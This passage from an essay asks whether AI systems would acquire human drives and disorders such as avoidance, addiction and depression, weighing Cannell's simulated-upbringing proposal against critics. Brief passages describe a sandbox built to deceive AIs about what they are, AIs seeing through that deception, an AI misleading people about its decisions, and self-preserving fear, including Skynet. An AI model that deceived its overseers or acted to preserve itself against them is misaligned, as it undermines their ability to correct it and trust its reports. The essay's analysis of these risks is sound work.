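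The model also correctly predicts what treatment would help. Forcing an overcautious fox to dig would show it that the burrows were safer than it believed, which is how exposure therapy works in people. Ball and Gunaydin (2022), in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, describe excessive avoidance as a core feature of anxiety disorders, post-traumatic stress and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and say that it keeps patients from confronting their false beliefs about danger. This suggests that the fox and the patients share a mechanism as well as a behaviour, at least for the part of a disorder that keeps it going. The model leaves out other parts, such as the way fear can make the feared outcome more likely. A student who is nervous about exams may do worse because of it, whereas the fox's fear does not attract badgers.

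### Beliefs that outlast the facts

Unlike the foxes, whose country never changes, a learner in a changing world also has to decide how quickly to discard old beliefs. In 2018 the neuroscientist Zachary Mainen argued that this could make machines prone to depression. Researchers were already using learning algorithms to study psychiatric patients, and Vice's *If AI Thinks Like a Human It May Get Depressed* quotes his suggestion that one could "reverse the arrow" and expect machines to go wrong as patients do.

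Mainen's argument starts from serotonin, a chemical that carries signals across large parts of the brain. He thinks that it mainly signals surprise and helps to break down outdated beliefs. In experiments described in The Next Web's *Future AI may hallucinate and get depressed* (2018), mice learned which of two paths led to water, and then the researchers moved the water. Serotonin levels rose when the mice were surprised, largely regardless of whether they found the water. Mice given a serotonin inhibitor took longer to learn the new arrangement. An earlier study from Mainen's laboratory, *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility* (Matias, Lottem and colleagues, 2017), found that serotonin neurons respond both when outcomes are better than expected and when they are worse. More recently, *Comparable roles for serotonin in rats and humans* reported that rats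 learned fastest from both reward and punishment after repeated doses of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin.

Mainen sees depression partly as a failure to adapt, as when someone cannot adjust to life after a severe injury. A machine may also need something to control how fast it revises its beliefs, and that control could be badly set. Suppose a learner expects −1 from a place that has just started to give +1 on every visit. If each visit moves its expectation 10 percent of the way towards the latest result, it will expect a gain after seven visits. At 1 percent, this takes 69 visits. A learner that avoids places where it expects a loss won't visit often enough to correct its expectation at either rate.

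Raising the learning rate doesn't solve the problem, because a fast learner overreacts to bad luck. Slow learning therefore protects against the hot stove effect, as Denrell and March found. A learning rate that prevents one fault makes the other more likely, and the best compromise depends on how noisy the world is and how often it changes.

Mainen expected machines to have an equivalent only if serotonin solves a general problem. It might be "just a biological quirk", as The Next Web's *Let's not accidentally build depressed robots* (2019) quotes him, in which case we could learn nothing about machines from its failures. Deciding when to discard a belief does seem to be a general problem. But the argument gives no reason to expect low mood or poor sleep in a program that revises its beliefs too slowly. It supports only a functional similarity to one component of depression, and Mainen did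 not present a machine that had this similarity.

Schulz and Dayan (2020), in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, made a broader version of the case. Acting perfectly in an uncertain world takes more computation than any brain or computer can manage, so both must rely on shortcuts, and both will fail where the shortcuts do. One of their examples is "cautious control" algorithms, which act less when uncertain. An algorithm that hardly acts learns little, so it may stop acting altogether. Some automated trading programs have withdrawn from the market in this way during sharp price swings, which made the swings worse. Schulz and Dayan leave emotions out of their comparison and think machines escape some human weaknesses, including boredom, fatigue and our severe limits on memory.

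### Habits without a purpose

Compulsions can start from a different shortcut. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) describes experiments in which rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then pair the food with something that makes the rats sick. Rats that have had little practice stop pressing the lever, but those that have had a lot keep pressing it even though the food now disgusts them.

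The usual explanation is that the rats have two ways of deciding. They can plan, by considering what the lever will produce and whether they want it. They can also act from habit, relying on a stored estimate that pressing the lever is good without considering the food. The two methods can lead to different valuations of the same reward. Rats will press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharine, but most choose saccharine when offered both.

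AI researchers use both methods too. "Model-based" learners predict the results of their actions, while "model-free" learners store values for the actions themselves. Planning adapts quickly but needs a lot of computation, so Schulz and Dayan conclude that a well-designed machine should have both, and will therefore be exposed to the same kind of misfire. An engineer could make it plan more often, and computers have more speed and memory for this than people do. Lasting habits of this kind are therefore likely in a machine that has to act quickly and with little computation, but less likely in one with time to plan.

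The avoidance trap can also preserve a ritual. Suppose an agent is hurt on a bridge, happens to ring a bell before its next crossing, and arrives safely. If it rings the bell every time after that, it will never find out that the bell makes no difference. It could find out by occasionally crossing without ringing the bell, but it believes that would be a serious risk.

### A signal that learning cannot cancel

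The best-known mathematical account of addiction comes from Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). It builds on an ordinary method of reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates how much future reward each situation will bring. When it moves from situation *S<sub>k</sub>* to situation *S<sub>l</sub>*, it calculates how far its estimate was wrong:

$$\delta = \gamma^{d}\,[R(S_l) + V(S_l)] - V(S_k)$$

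*R(S<sub>l</sub>)* is the reward it receives on arrival, and *V* is its current estimate of the future reward from a situation. The discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1, and raising it to the power of the delay *d* makes later rewards count for less. The result, *δ*, is positive if things went better than expected and negative if they went worse. The agent then corrects its estimate by a fraction *η* of the error:

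$$V(S_k) \leftarrow V(S_k) + \eta\,\delta$$

Once the estimate is right, *δ* is zero and learning stops. Many neuroscientists think that brief bursts of the brain chemical dopamine carry this error signal. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, however well the user predicts its effects, so Redish changed the equation:

$$\delta = \max\{\gamma^{d}\,[R(S_l) + V(S_l)] - V(S_k) + D(S_l),\; D(S_l)\}$$

*D(S<sub>l</sub>)* is the extra dopamine that the drug produces. The "max" takes the larger of the two quantities, so *δ* can never fall below *D*.

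Redish ran one simulation with a drug reward of 1 and a *D* of 0.025. Suppose also that *η* is 0.1, that there is no delay, and that nothing of value follows the drug. The agent's estimate rises to 1, as it would for food. The food estimate would stay there, but each further dose of the drug adds 0.0025, so 400 doses add as much as the drug's original reward. This growth depends on the "max", because if *D* were just added to the reward, the estimate would settle at 1.025.

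In Redish's simulations, agents preferred the drug more strongly as they gained experience with it, although a large enough alternative reward could still draw them away. Raising the price reduced drug-taking only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. Redish doubted that values in a real brain grow without limit. When he made dopamine one percent less effective with every dose, the values stayed finite and the simulated behaviour was similar.

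Experiments on rats have given the model mixed support. In one that Redish recounts, rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, and the experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model implies that the remaining lever should keep gaining value, but the results did not fit. Another test used blocking, in which an animal that already knows that a light predicts food learns nothing about a tone added to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. If a drug always produces an error signal, blocking should fail, but early studies found blocking with drugs. In 2014, however, Jaffe and colleagues found that rats with an unusually strong response to nicotine showed blocking for food but not for nicotine. The model may therefore describe a vulnerable minority, which would match the pattern in people, since most drug users do not become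 addicts.

This mechanism is easy to avoid in an artificial learner. Standard learning programs have no *D*. They learn the size of a reward, even a very large one, and then stop raising their estimate of its value. To reproduce the addiction in Redish's model, something in the simulated world would have to write directly to the agent's error signal, through a bug or because the agent could alter its own learning code. Designers lose nothing by leaving that out, so this form of addiction is possible in a machine but not likely.

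### Bait, impatience and near misses

Addiction may also arise in other ways. Later in 2018, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir tried to apply Redish's idea to the video game Snake in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A snake moves around a grid, grows when it eats, and dies if it hits a wall or itself. Alongside the normal seed, they added a "drug" that gave a larger reward but made the snake grow much more, which made it harder to steer. The drug was worth 1.5 seeds and added four squares in one version, and was worth six seeds and added eight in another.

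Agents in a world where the drug did nothing scored significantly higher than agents in either drug world. The agents in the drug worlds ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant, and Behzadan and colleagues suggest that these agents may have settled on a poor compromise. The game is also harder to learn when the snake grows by eight squares at a bite, which could lower the scores without any craving. Because the drug was an ordinary reward with no *D*, the experiment did not test the central feature of Redish's model.

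Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition that guarantees the drug's immediate reward outweighs anything the snake could gain by refusing it. With their settings, the drug would have to be worth more than 55 seeds. They describe the six-seed version as meeting this condition, but it falls far short. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so addiction could still occur below that level, though the results are weak evidence for it. They thought more exploration would solve the problem but would require more training.

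Impatience could make a learner take such bait without any error in its calculations. The snake's discount factor was 0.9 per move, so a seed twenty moves away counted for only 12 percent of its value. People's impatience can also reverse their preferences as a reward gets closer, which Redish connects with addiction. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. They will take 10 today over 15 tomorrow, because the 15 is worth only 7.5 to them now. Offered 10 in ten days or 15 in eleven, they prefer the 15, but when the tenth day comes they switch to the 10. A smoker who wants this cigarette but hopes to refuse the next one shows the same pattern. Standard learners discount by a constant factor per step, which never produces this reversal. An engineer would have to build it in, as Redish did by combining several learners with different discount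 factors.

*Disordered gambling* points out that the 2004 model seems to give drugs a unique power to addict, which makes it hard to explain gambling, where no drug is involved. Redish now regards addiction as a symptom with many possible causes, and he and his colleagues built a separate model for gambling in 2007. In that model, an agent must work out what kind of situation it is in. A win raises the value of the situation, but a loss can lead the agent to decide that it was in a different situation, so it still values the original one highly. The simulated agents were especially susceptible to surprising wins and near misses, and Redish compares this to the way gamblers explain away their losses.

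This mechanism is a better candidate for producing addiction in machines than the drug equation, because the fault comes from an ability that a capable learner needs. To learn that a lever works only when a light is on, an agent must be able to classify its losses as belonging to a different situation from its wins. If it does this too readily, it can keep gambling on a machine that hasn't paid out since the first win. More cautious classification would reduce the problem, but the agent would then adapt more slowly when the situation really had changed.

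### When mistakes are cheap

An engineer who runs a simulation has remedies that no parent or therapist has. The engineer could copy a fox before it reaches a burrow, let the copy dig, and give the original the result. Thousands of foxes could also pool their experience, so that one fox's bad luck with badgers would hardly affect what the rest believed. Schulz and Dayan suggest correcting a badly adjusted setting directly, or changing what the agent experiences so that it encounters evidence against its fears. With enough computing time for copies and restarts, the engineer could overcome the avoidance trap.

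Each of these remedies also makes the upbringing less like a human one. People have one life, learn mostly from their own experience, and cannot restore an earlier version of themselves after an injury. An agent raised under those conditions would have to choose between safety and information, as the fox does, and some agents would be unlucky early on. Robots that learn in the physical world are already partly in this position, because a fall can break them.

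## Raising an AI in a virtual human society

An engineer could also keep the upbringing human on purpose. Cannell proposed this in 2010, in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, as a way of making AI safe. His AIs would grow up together in a closed virtual world, believing that they were human, and would be friendly to humans "because they will think like and think they are humans". Researchers usually assumed instead that an AI would know what it was and that humans existed, and looked for a way to keep it friendly anyway.

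The AIs' minds would follow a design loosely inspired by the human brain. Cannell expected a community of them rather than one giant mind, because smaller minds can think faster when signals have less distance to travel. The operators could pause the world, rewind it, and listen to any inhabitant's thoughts. The world might be a copy of ours or an invention, such as a colony ship reaching a new solar system, which would explain the small population. If there were too few AIs to fill the world, simpler programs could play the other characters.

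Cannell planned to start the simulation perhaps a few generations back, with brain-like minds already in place, rather than evolve its inhabitants. Selection would therefore have almost no time to give them hunger or jealousy, and the designers would have to build in any inborn drives.

Cannell expected the upbringing to supply most of the rest. In the discussion below the post, he described the brain as hardware and algorithms, and the mind as what a brain learns, including beliefs, ideas and personality. He argued that Einstein raised by wolves would have had the same brain but would have been severely disabled by our standards. He counted morality as learned, calling it "a complex social construct", and thought that AIs in a world very close to ours would develop similar moralities. The Einstein example is good evidence that a human brain needs a human upbringing, but it doesn't show that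 the upbringing would work without a human brain, and it wouldn't give a wolf a human mind.

### The replies in 2010

One commenter pointed out that many humans are not friendly to humans. Cannell answered that most are, and that the designers would have a lot of control over this. Another commenter thought people are mostly friendly to those about as powerful as themselves, citing abusive police officers and how rarely adults take children seriously. This objection is more serious, because the AIs might well end up more powerful than we are. Cannell eventually conceded that a safe AI would have to meet a much higher standard than even idealized human morality, and defended his proposal as an additional safeguard.

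Others thought that clever AIs would notice the deception. One compared the plan to ten-year-olds trying to fool a brilliant and manipulative adult. Cannell replied that minds formed inside the simulated world would have nothing to compare it with, and asked how his critics knew that they weren't in a simulation themselves. If the critics were right, Cannell would lose one of his two reasons for expecting the AIs to be friendly, because they would no longer think they were human. They might still think like humans, since habits learned over a childhood would probably survive the discovery.

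Another commenter accused Cannell of "putting an entire civilization into a jar for economic gain". Cannell admitted that he hadn't considered the moral implications and called them complex. He said people feel no guilt about the simple simulated worlds they already create for amusement, but that this would have to change at some point. The objection is stronger if the method works, because the more closely the inhabitants resemble people, the more reason there is to think it is possible to wrong them.

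Some commenters doubted that AIs raised this way would resemble humans. One argued that human society adapted to limits that AIs don't have, so a society of AIs might not need morals like ours. Another said that our basic instincts evolved for escaping predators and finding food and mates, and that an AI that was rational from the start would not need them. Cannell responded mainly by defending the efficiency of the brain's learning algorithm, which doesn't answer the point about instincts. Yudkowsky makes a related objection, that an upbringing has no effect without the inherited machinery it normally acts on.

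### Copying empathy

In 2022 Cannell published a revised proposal, *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, in which he calls the earlier post "prescient but flawed". A simbox is a simulation sandbox, and LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". The simulated world is now mainly a test. Researchers would put small societies of agents into it, see how the agents treated one another, and keep improving the mind designs that produced the most capable and altruistic ones. The agents would still believe they were human, in a broad sense that covers most thinking beings.

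Most of these worlds would have magic instead of technology. The agents would have to cooperate and compete to survive, until one of them gained enough power to decide everyone's fate. In one scenario, the winner can either sacrifice its own life to bring the others back, or rule permanently over a world without them. Researchers could also take the losers out of several such worlds and ask them which world they would prefer to live in.

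Cannell thinks that three things determine what a mind becomes: its objective, its initial architecture and its training environment. He expects the first two to be much the same in all highly intelligent systems, so a designer's main influence is over the environment. The common objective is *empowerment*, which roughly means keeping as much control over the future as possible. A standard way to measure it is by how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens next. If the agent can reliably bring about *n* different outcomes, then

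$$\text{empowerment} = \log_2 n$$

in bits. An agent at a crossroads with four open roads has 2 bits, and one that can only stay where it is or go back has 1. A dead agent has one possible outcome, so its empowerment is zero, the lowest possible value. Cannell infers that fear of death would follow from empowerment alone, and he explains much of human ambition in the same way. However, an agent that avoids death only because it has worked this out is acting on a reason, not a drive.

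Empowerment also doesn't explain some human wants. A creature that sought only empowerment would accumulate food and power but would rarely raise children, so evolution had to add other motives, such as lust and love. This was difficult because the brain learns most of its concepts after birth, so genes can't specify which neurons will represent another person's distress.

Cannell's proposed solution is *correlation-guided proxy matching*. An older part of the brain contains crude inborn detectors, such as one for faces that responds to a pattern about as simple as a smiley. When a baby sees a real face, this detector fires, and so do the neurons elsewhere that are learning to recognize faces. Because the two fire together, the old circuit can find the learned one, connect to it and benefit from its greater accuracy. Empathy could develop similarly, with inborn responses to facial expressions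 and tone of voice helping the brain find its learned model of what other people feel.

Cannell would train some early agents and find the circuits in their networks that represent what others want. He would then give later agents trimmed versions of those circuits as their starting detectors, rather than copying all the brain's inborn ones. An agent would start out selfish, because it needs to pursue its own empowerment to learn, and would gradually come to value the empowerment of others. The agent might learn badly if this change came too early, and might already be powerful and selfish if it came too late.

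In this version, the brain-like design gives the AI its way of learning, its curiosity, its desire for control, and a mechanism by which other people's wishes can come to matter to it. The upbringing supplies language, culture and other people. The designers can also choose what to leave out, and Cannell wants to leave out religions that promise a reward for good behaviour. If agents believed in one, researchers could not tell whether an agent was kind or only hoping for heaven. Bayesian Investor's *LOVE in a simbox* (2022), a blog review of the proposal, takes this worry as a sign that Cannell overestimates how much AIs will resemble humans.

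Even people who find the general approach plausible disagree about how much has to be designed in. Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AI safety*, agrees with Cannell that much of the brain is a general learning system, but thinks it has many more inborn drives than Cannell believes. Byrnes thinks the desire for status is innate, whereas Cannell thinks children learn to seek status because what their parents think has a huge effect on what happens to them. Byrnes also guesses that humans have about thirty separate social instincts, and suspects that Cannell expects about five.

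Byrnes has a good argument that some drives are inborn. An animal in the wrong surroundings may be fine for a long time and then drown or get eaten, so it can't learn by trial and error which places to avoid. It needs an inborn liking for the right ones. This applies less to a simulated agent that keeps its memories when it restarts, since it could learn to avoid cliffs by falling off them. But it wouldn't learn to want admiration that way. If Byrnes is right that the desire for status is inborn, agents in a simulated society will lack it unless their designers include it, however human their upbringing is.

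Some existing projects resemble parts of the proposal. In *scaling alignment*, the company Softmax describes its plan to train agents together in simple game-like worlds until small groups learn to share a goal, much as the cells of a body do. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) put agents with different moral dispositions into a simulated prehistoric society of hunter-gatherers, but these agents were language models that had already learned from human writing.

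### Whether the faults come too

A method that reproduces human kindness may also reproduce human faults. Cannell, the best-known advocate of a virtual upbringing, addresses this only in part. He expects an AI to share most of our cognitive biases, at least those that have held up in later research, and notes that language models already show some of them. He expects it to resemble us much less in its emotions. In a footnote, he writes that AIs will have little need for the hundred or so known human reflexes and instincts, and will not suffer much from lacking most human emotions. He asks whether we would call a person inhuman for having no fear, anger, jealousy, pride, envy or sadness.

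He says little about mental breakdown. He acknowledges that evolution sometimes produces brains that are "unaligned or broken in various ways", but considers this irrelevant, just as a broken laptop is no evidence that computers don't work. He wants to copy the brain at its best, and his example is a combination of Jesus and the mathematician John von Neumann.

The laptop comparison works for faults that come from damage, but not for the misplaced fear of Meacham and Bergstrom's foxes, which came from early bad luck. A simbox is meant to be a harsh place where agents compete to survive, so some will probably have similar bad luck. Cannell does not discuss faults that an undamaged mind could learn.

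His own account of empathy suggests another source of trouble. He thinks crude inborn detectors explain why people get angry at inanimate objects, feel attracted to pictures, and may be attracted to close relatives they grew up apart from. The matching also has to happen during a certain period of childhood, and can go wrong if the child's surroundings are too unusual. An AI that acquired its concern for others this way might become attached to something that merely set off its detector, such as a crying doll. Cannell's replacement detectors might be more accurate than a baby's, which should make such mistakes rarer.

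In the review, Bayesian Investor expects an AI with human-style altruism to have some real concern for others and some desire to look virtuous. It might then try to convince people that it had made the right decisions for them, whether or not it had. Bayesian Investor also accepts that people mostly learn altruism, but adds that the learning may depend on genetic nudges that evolution took up to half a billion years to produce. Finding replacements by trial and error could require too many simulated worlds to be practical.

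Cannell's tests might not remove unhappy agents either, because they measure intelligence and altruism. A clever, generous and constantly anxious agent could score very well. Cannell suggests that the designers might avoid or fake some of the pain. He thinks empowerment can't fully explain human suffering, because some people kill themselves, and an agent that sought only empowerment would never do that unless it believed in a better afterlife. This gives designers a reason to leave out some features of the human mind, but they would need to know which ones produce the suffering and whether kindness depends on them.

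### How human the world would have to be

In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues (2025) examine the related project of studying simulated humans to learn about real ones. They argue that the findings will carry over only if the simulated and real humans are similar enough in five respects: control structure, environment and body, history, society, and institutions.

An agent's control structure is whatever determines what it does next. Kugele and colleagues use a nineteenth-century pocket watch to show why behaviour is a poor guide to this structure. After watching the hands for a few hours, a programmer could create an on-screen watch whose hands turn at exactly the same rates. But the real watch stops after several days if nobody winds it. Friction gradually makes it less accurate, and a strong magnet may ruin it. None of this happens to the copy, which has no spring or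 gears. Similarly, an AI that behaves like a healthy person might never break down as people do, because it might lack the parts that fail in them.

The environment and body matter because they determine what an agent can perceive. Human skin has four kinds of receptor for pressure and stretching, and the brain combines their signals into the feel of, say, a smooth table. Simulated worlds mostly provide vision. Even a tick senses more than most of them offer, since it can detect touch, smell, temperature, humidity and light. A designer who wanted an agent to find comfort in being held would have to give it at least some sense of touch.

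A person's history includes both ancestry and personal experience. Babies are born with reflexes for sucking and stepping, and presumably with basic motives too. Scientists can't observe those motives directly, so they don't know exactly what to build into an AI. Later experiences, such as abuse or the death of a loved one, can permanently change how a person sees the world. A simulated childhood could include such events, but they may not have the same effect if the AI's inborn traits don't match a human's.

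Kugele and colleagues report that, under stress, people in strongly collectivist cultures often turn to family and friends, while those in strongly individualist cultures are more likely to withdraw and ruminate. This may help to explain why depression is more common in Western countries. If so, growing up in different simulated villages might make two AIs with the same brain-like design differ in how easily they become depressed.

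Bayesian Investor thinks a small village could reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but not how an agent would treat outsiders. Cannell's hardware estimates also imply a society of near-clones. He expects a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors to run between 100 and 1,000 agents at normal human speed, but only if they share most of their skills, concepts and memories. He would spread them over parallel copies of the world to make the duplication less noticeable. With 100 copies, an agent would learn almost 100 times faster than one would expect, and it might dream about things that had happened to its doubles. Like foxes that pooled their experience, such agents might also escape some of the fears that people acquire.

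Institutions are the fifth requirement. A judge reaches a verdict with the help of written laws, precedents, lawyers and a jury, so a simulated judge without a legal system would not be doing the same thing. Some anxieties, such as exam nerves, also depend on institutions.

Kugele and colleagues need all five likenesses because they are asking whether research on virtual humans can tell us about people in general. A claim about a single drive may need fewer. Thirst, for example, requires a body that loses water and some way of sensing the loss, but not a society with courts. Kugele and colleagues also assume that minds depend fundamentally on bodies and surroundings. A reader who doubts this will set a lower standard, as Cannell does, because he thinks the exact physics of a simulated world hardly matters to intelligence.

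They consider a full match possible in theory but out of reach for the foreseeable future. Part of their argument is outdated, because they treat thinking in language as a major obstacle and language models have since become very good at it. But their warning that partial likeness can mislead still applies. Mice share much of our ancestry and biology, yet fewer than 8 percent of cancer treatments that looked promising in animals have led to successful treatments in people.

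### The price of evolving the drives

A designer who doesn't know which drives to build in could try to evolve them. This would avoid having to understand the brain, but it could take a huge amount of energy. Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence, the singularity*, calculates the total as

$$E = g\,p\,e$$

where *g* is the number of generations, *p* is the size of the population, and *e* is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature.

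Winfield starts with a simulated robot whose neural network is about the size of a nematode worm's, which has 302 neurons. The robot uses about 9 joules an hour, roughly 2,000 times as much as a real animal of that size. A network as complex as the human brain might need 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> times as much energy. Winfield estimates that a human-like creature would need about 0.1 exajoules (10<sup>17</sup> joules). At the middle of that range, this would be enough to run one simulated life for about thirteen years.

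Winfield then multiplies this energy estimate by a million to cover the population, the generations, other species evolving alongside, and failed attempts. The result is 100,000 exajoules for evolving a human-equivalent mind, or nearly 200 years of the world's energy use at the 2010 rate of about 539 exajoules a year. He calls the factor of a million very optimistic. A population of 1,000 evolving for 1,000 generations would account for all of it, leaving no allowance for other species or failed attempts.

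The estimate depends heavily on how much energy it takes to run one mind. Cannell thinks a human-level mind could eventually run on about 10 watts, because a brain does. Thirteen years at 10 watts comes to about 4 billion joules, some 25 million times less than Winfield's figure. A million such lives would use about as much energy as the world did in four minutes of 2010, not counting the energy needed to simulate their surroundings. Winfield would probably reject this comparison, since he conjectures that simulating a complex system always takes more energy than the system itself uses. His figure is a reason to doubt that anyone could have evolved a human-like mind with the computers he considered, but it doesn't rule out doing so with much more efficient ones.

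A more realistic world would cost even more. Winfield, who has long experience of writing simulators, says each additional 1 percent of fidelity adds far more than 1 percent to the cost. Cannell hopes to save money by computing only what the agents observe, and he avoids the cost of simulating evolution by starting from a brain-like design. But without evolution, the designers have to decide which drives to include, and they may get the list wrong.

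### A human mind in the wrong place

Scanning a person's brain and reproducing it in a computer, neuron by neuron, would avoid that problem, because the copy would include all the inherited machinery. Hanson considers this the most likely route to human-level AI. Dourado, in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, accepts that it may be technically possible but predicts that the copies would almost certainly go insane.

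Dourado, a former student of Hanson's, argues that human minds are still suited to the life of Stone Age foragers and already cope badly with grain, sweets and desk jobs. He says 15 percent of people in developed countries are severely depressed. A copied mind could not get cancer or heart disease, but it would live much further from ancestral conditions than any office worker does. Engineers might send it the signals that a brain receives from sunlight, exercise and a forager's diet, but Dourado thinks they might overlook thousands of such factors for every one they remembered.

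If this is right, the copy would break down because it shared human needs, such as the need for sunlight, and a program without those needs would not have this problem. The argument also complicates Cannell's reply to Byrnes, who worried that agents might behave differently once they left the simulated world. Cannell answered that people's surroundings changed greatly between the years 0 and 2000, yet this seems to have had little effect on how well their values align with one another's. Mental health could still have worsened even if values such as kindness did not change, since Kugele and colleagues also suspect that the pressures of modern life have contributed to depression and anxiety.

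"Almost certainly" is too strong, though. By Dourado's own figure, 85 percent of people in developed countries are not severely depressed, even though many work at desks. Brains can also adapt to missing inputs. Cannell gives the example of blind people who learn to find their way by echoes, using parts of the brain that normally process sight. And a copied mind need not lack a body, because engineers could simulate one, even if they got many of the details wrong.

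An AI raised in a simulation should be safer than a copied adult, since its senses and habits would develop around the body it actually had. It would still be at risk if its design included a human need that its world did not meet. If designers gave it a human attachment to other people to make it kind, and then ran it alone on a server, that attachment could make it lonely.

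## The case that human drives and faults would not appear

Sceptics about simulated upbringings think an AI would not be lonely, frightened or jealous unless it had the parts that produce those feelings in people. Yudkowsky set out this view in 2001, when he pictured an AI's mind as a program written mostly by people. He accepted that evolved creatures would have goals centred on themselves, but the AI he had in mind would not descend from generations that had to survive and breed. He also thought an instinct such as anger has too many interacting parts to appear in source code by itself.

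### A punch in the nose

Someone who is punched in the nose gets a rush of adrenaline, makes fists, and wants to hit back before thinking about it. Yudkowsky imagines punching a young AI that has a body. The AI would turn its attention to the fist, because something bad and unexpected had happened, and look for a way to prevent another punch. An AI that knew nothing about people might decide to stand somewhere else next time. If it knew that people usually act on purpose, it would expect the attacker to aim for its nose wherever it stood, so it might ask whether the punch had been necessary and whether it should punch itself every so often. Once a programmer had explained that it shouldn't, it might ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it.

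The AI would take much longer to think of hitting back, because hurting the attacker does not in itself achieve anything it wants. It would have to work out that the attacker meant to harm it, that two people can be opponents, as in chess, and that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back.

An AI would find even the idea of a personal attack difficult. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that directs a city's traffic needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to do it well. Someone who hates the AI removes one gigabyte. The AI can see that it now has too little memory and that congestion will get worse, but it has no particular reason to think the attacker was aiming at the AI rather than at the memory or the traffic. People see at once that the AI was the target because they are born ready to treat one another as persons, with friends and enemies. The AI would have to learn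 that people think this way, and even then it would not feel targeted.

The AI could still conclude that hitting back was useful, or a programmer could tell it so. It would then hit back when this served its goals and hold back when it didn't, for example if onlookers would destroy any machine that struck a human. It would have a reason to retaliate but no drive to, so no grudge could develop.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about pain. Pain makes an animal less likely to repeat what hurt it, warns it of damage, and forces it to pay attention. An AI could serve the same purposes by reasoning. If it slipped on a banana peel while crossing a room, it might realise that it had ignored a prompt to look at the floor, and give such prompts more weight in future. If it had broken a toe, it could reason that putting weight on the toe would make the fracture worse and leave it less able to cross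 other rooms. It would then limp much as a person does, and an onlooker might assume that it was in pain. But an AI that had only reasoned this way would feel no pain, so pain could not drive it insane as it can a person. The argument therefore covers faults as well as drives, because an AI that lacked an instinct would also lack the faults that instinct can cause.

### Why the AI would not give itself an instinct

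Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would not need instincts in order to act quickly. He was answering a common objection, that such an AI would install them because an instinct is faster than a calculation. His argument depends on the hardware. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections working at once, but each manages only about 200 steps a second. The AI he imagined had thirty-two processors, each taking two billion steps a second. In a fifth of a second, roughly a person's reaction time, a brain can fit in 40 steps one after another, while one of these processors can fit in 400 million. The brain therefore needs its response ready in advance, but the AI has time to go through its reasons again every time.

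If rechecking the reasons for a punch takes one millisecond, which is Yudkowsky's figure, and throwing it takes a hundred, an instinct that skipped the check would make the AI about one percent faster. It would also sometimes make the AI hit people when rechecking would have led it not to, such as when the attacker was a small child. The less the instinct took circumstances into account, the worse this trade would be. The AI would judge the trade by the goals it already had, and would almost certainly turn it down.

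Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for the machine he described, but today's systems are built differently. Neural networks run on chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel, and a language model writes its reasoning a word or part of a word at a time, so a long chain of thought can take minutes. A ready-made response may save such a system a lot of time. Yudkowsky expected that later AIs might match the brain's parallelism, but he presumed they would also stay fast at long chains of reasoning.

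The argument also assumes that the AI can choose its instincts. A mature AI might reject an instinct for good reasons, but a network in training does not approve each change before it happens. If quick retaliation earned a reward, training could make it a habit before the network could evaluate whether it was wise.

### A lever without the machine

In 2008 Yudkowsky addressed upbringing with a story from a science fiction series that he had heard about second-hand. The heroes have to steer their ship between asteroids, while their alien enemies can make their own ships immaterial and fly straight through. The heroes capture an alien ship, pry off the lever that controls this ability and take it home, and their own ship can then fly through asteroids too. Yudkowsky used the name "detached lever fallacy" for the mistake of expecting a lever to work without the machinery it was attached to.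 The word "apple" is a lever of this kind. English speakers who read it think of how an apple looks and tastes and how to hold one, but a program with none of this knowledge has only five letters in its database.

He thought that people who wanted to make an AI kind by giving it loving parents were making the same mistake. A childhood shapes a child only because the child's brain is built to respond to it, and a fish or a lizard given the same upbringing would not acquire a religion or an education. People easily overlook the brain's role because childhoods visibly differ, while brains are hidden and much alike. Children also do more than copy what is around them. Those who grow up hearing a mixture of broken languages without a proper grammar develop a new language that has one. Nor do children absorb everything they are taught, and the Soviet Union failed when it tried to raise selfless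 workers.

The argument also holds that a trait that depends on the environment takes more design than a fixed one. An animal that grows thick fur in cold weather needs everything that an always-furry animal needs, plus a way to sense the cold and a connection from that sense to the fur. Similarly, an AI that becomes kind only if its parents are kind is harder to design than one that is simply kind, so a programmer who cannot write the second cannot write the first. Yudkowsky made the same point about resentment. Somebody would have to write code that detected low status, produced a lasting hatred of the programmers and connected the two, and he could not see why anyone would do that. On this view, neglect might not affect an AI that lacked whatever makes a neglected child anxious.

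One reader pointed out that a program that multiplies any two numbers is simpler than one that multiplies any two except 6 and 13, because someone has to add the exception. Another reader replied that this is true of algorithms in general, not specifically of intelligence. The point still limits the lever argument, because a designer has to do extra work to prevent a response that follows from a general ability. For example, a learner that avoids whatever has hurt it will come to avoid a bridge after an accident there, without any machinery specific to bridges. Resentment of low status does not seem to follow from any general ability in this way. The lever argument is therefore much stronger against social emotions than against the fears and habits that an agent can pick up by trial and error.

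### Fear without a limbic system

The science fiction writer Peter Watts (2012) reached a similar conclusion from anatomy in *Pursuant to Last Post's Comment Thread about Machine Suffering*. He was discussing Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films that attacks humanity because it feels threatened. Watts said that human fears and desires originate in brain structures that evolved over millions of years. Skynet has no limbic system, the group of structures most associated with emotion, so he argued that it would not fear for its life as an evolved animal does. He added that intelligence, and even self-awareness, need not come with any agenda.

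He made an exception for copied brains, because an accurate copy of a whole brain would behave much like the original and have wants and needs. He did not claim to know whether it would be conscious. As far as he knew, researchers had only modelled small columns of neurons.

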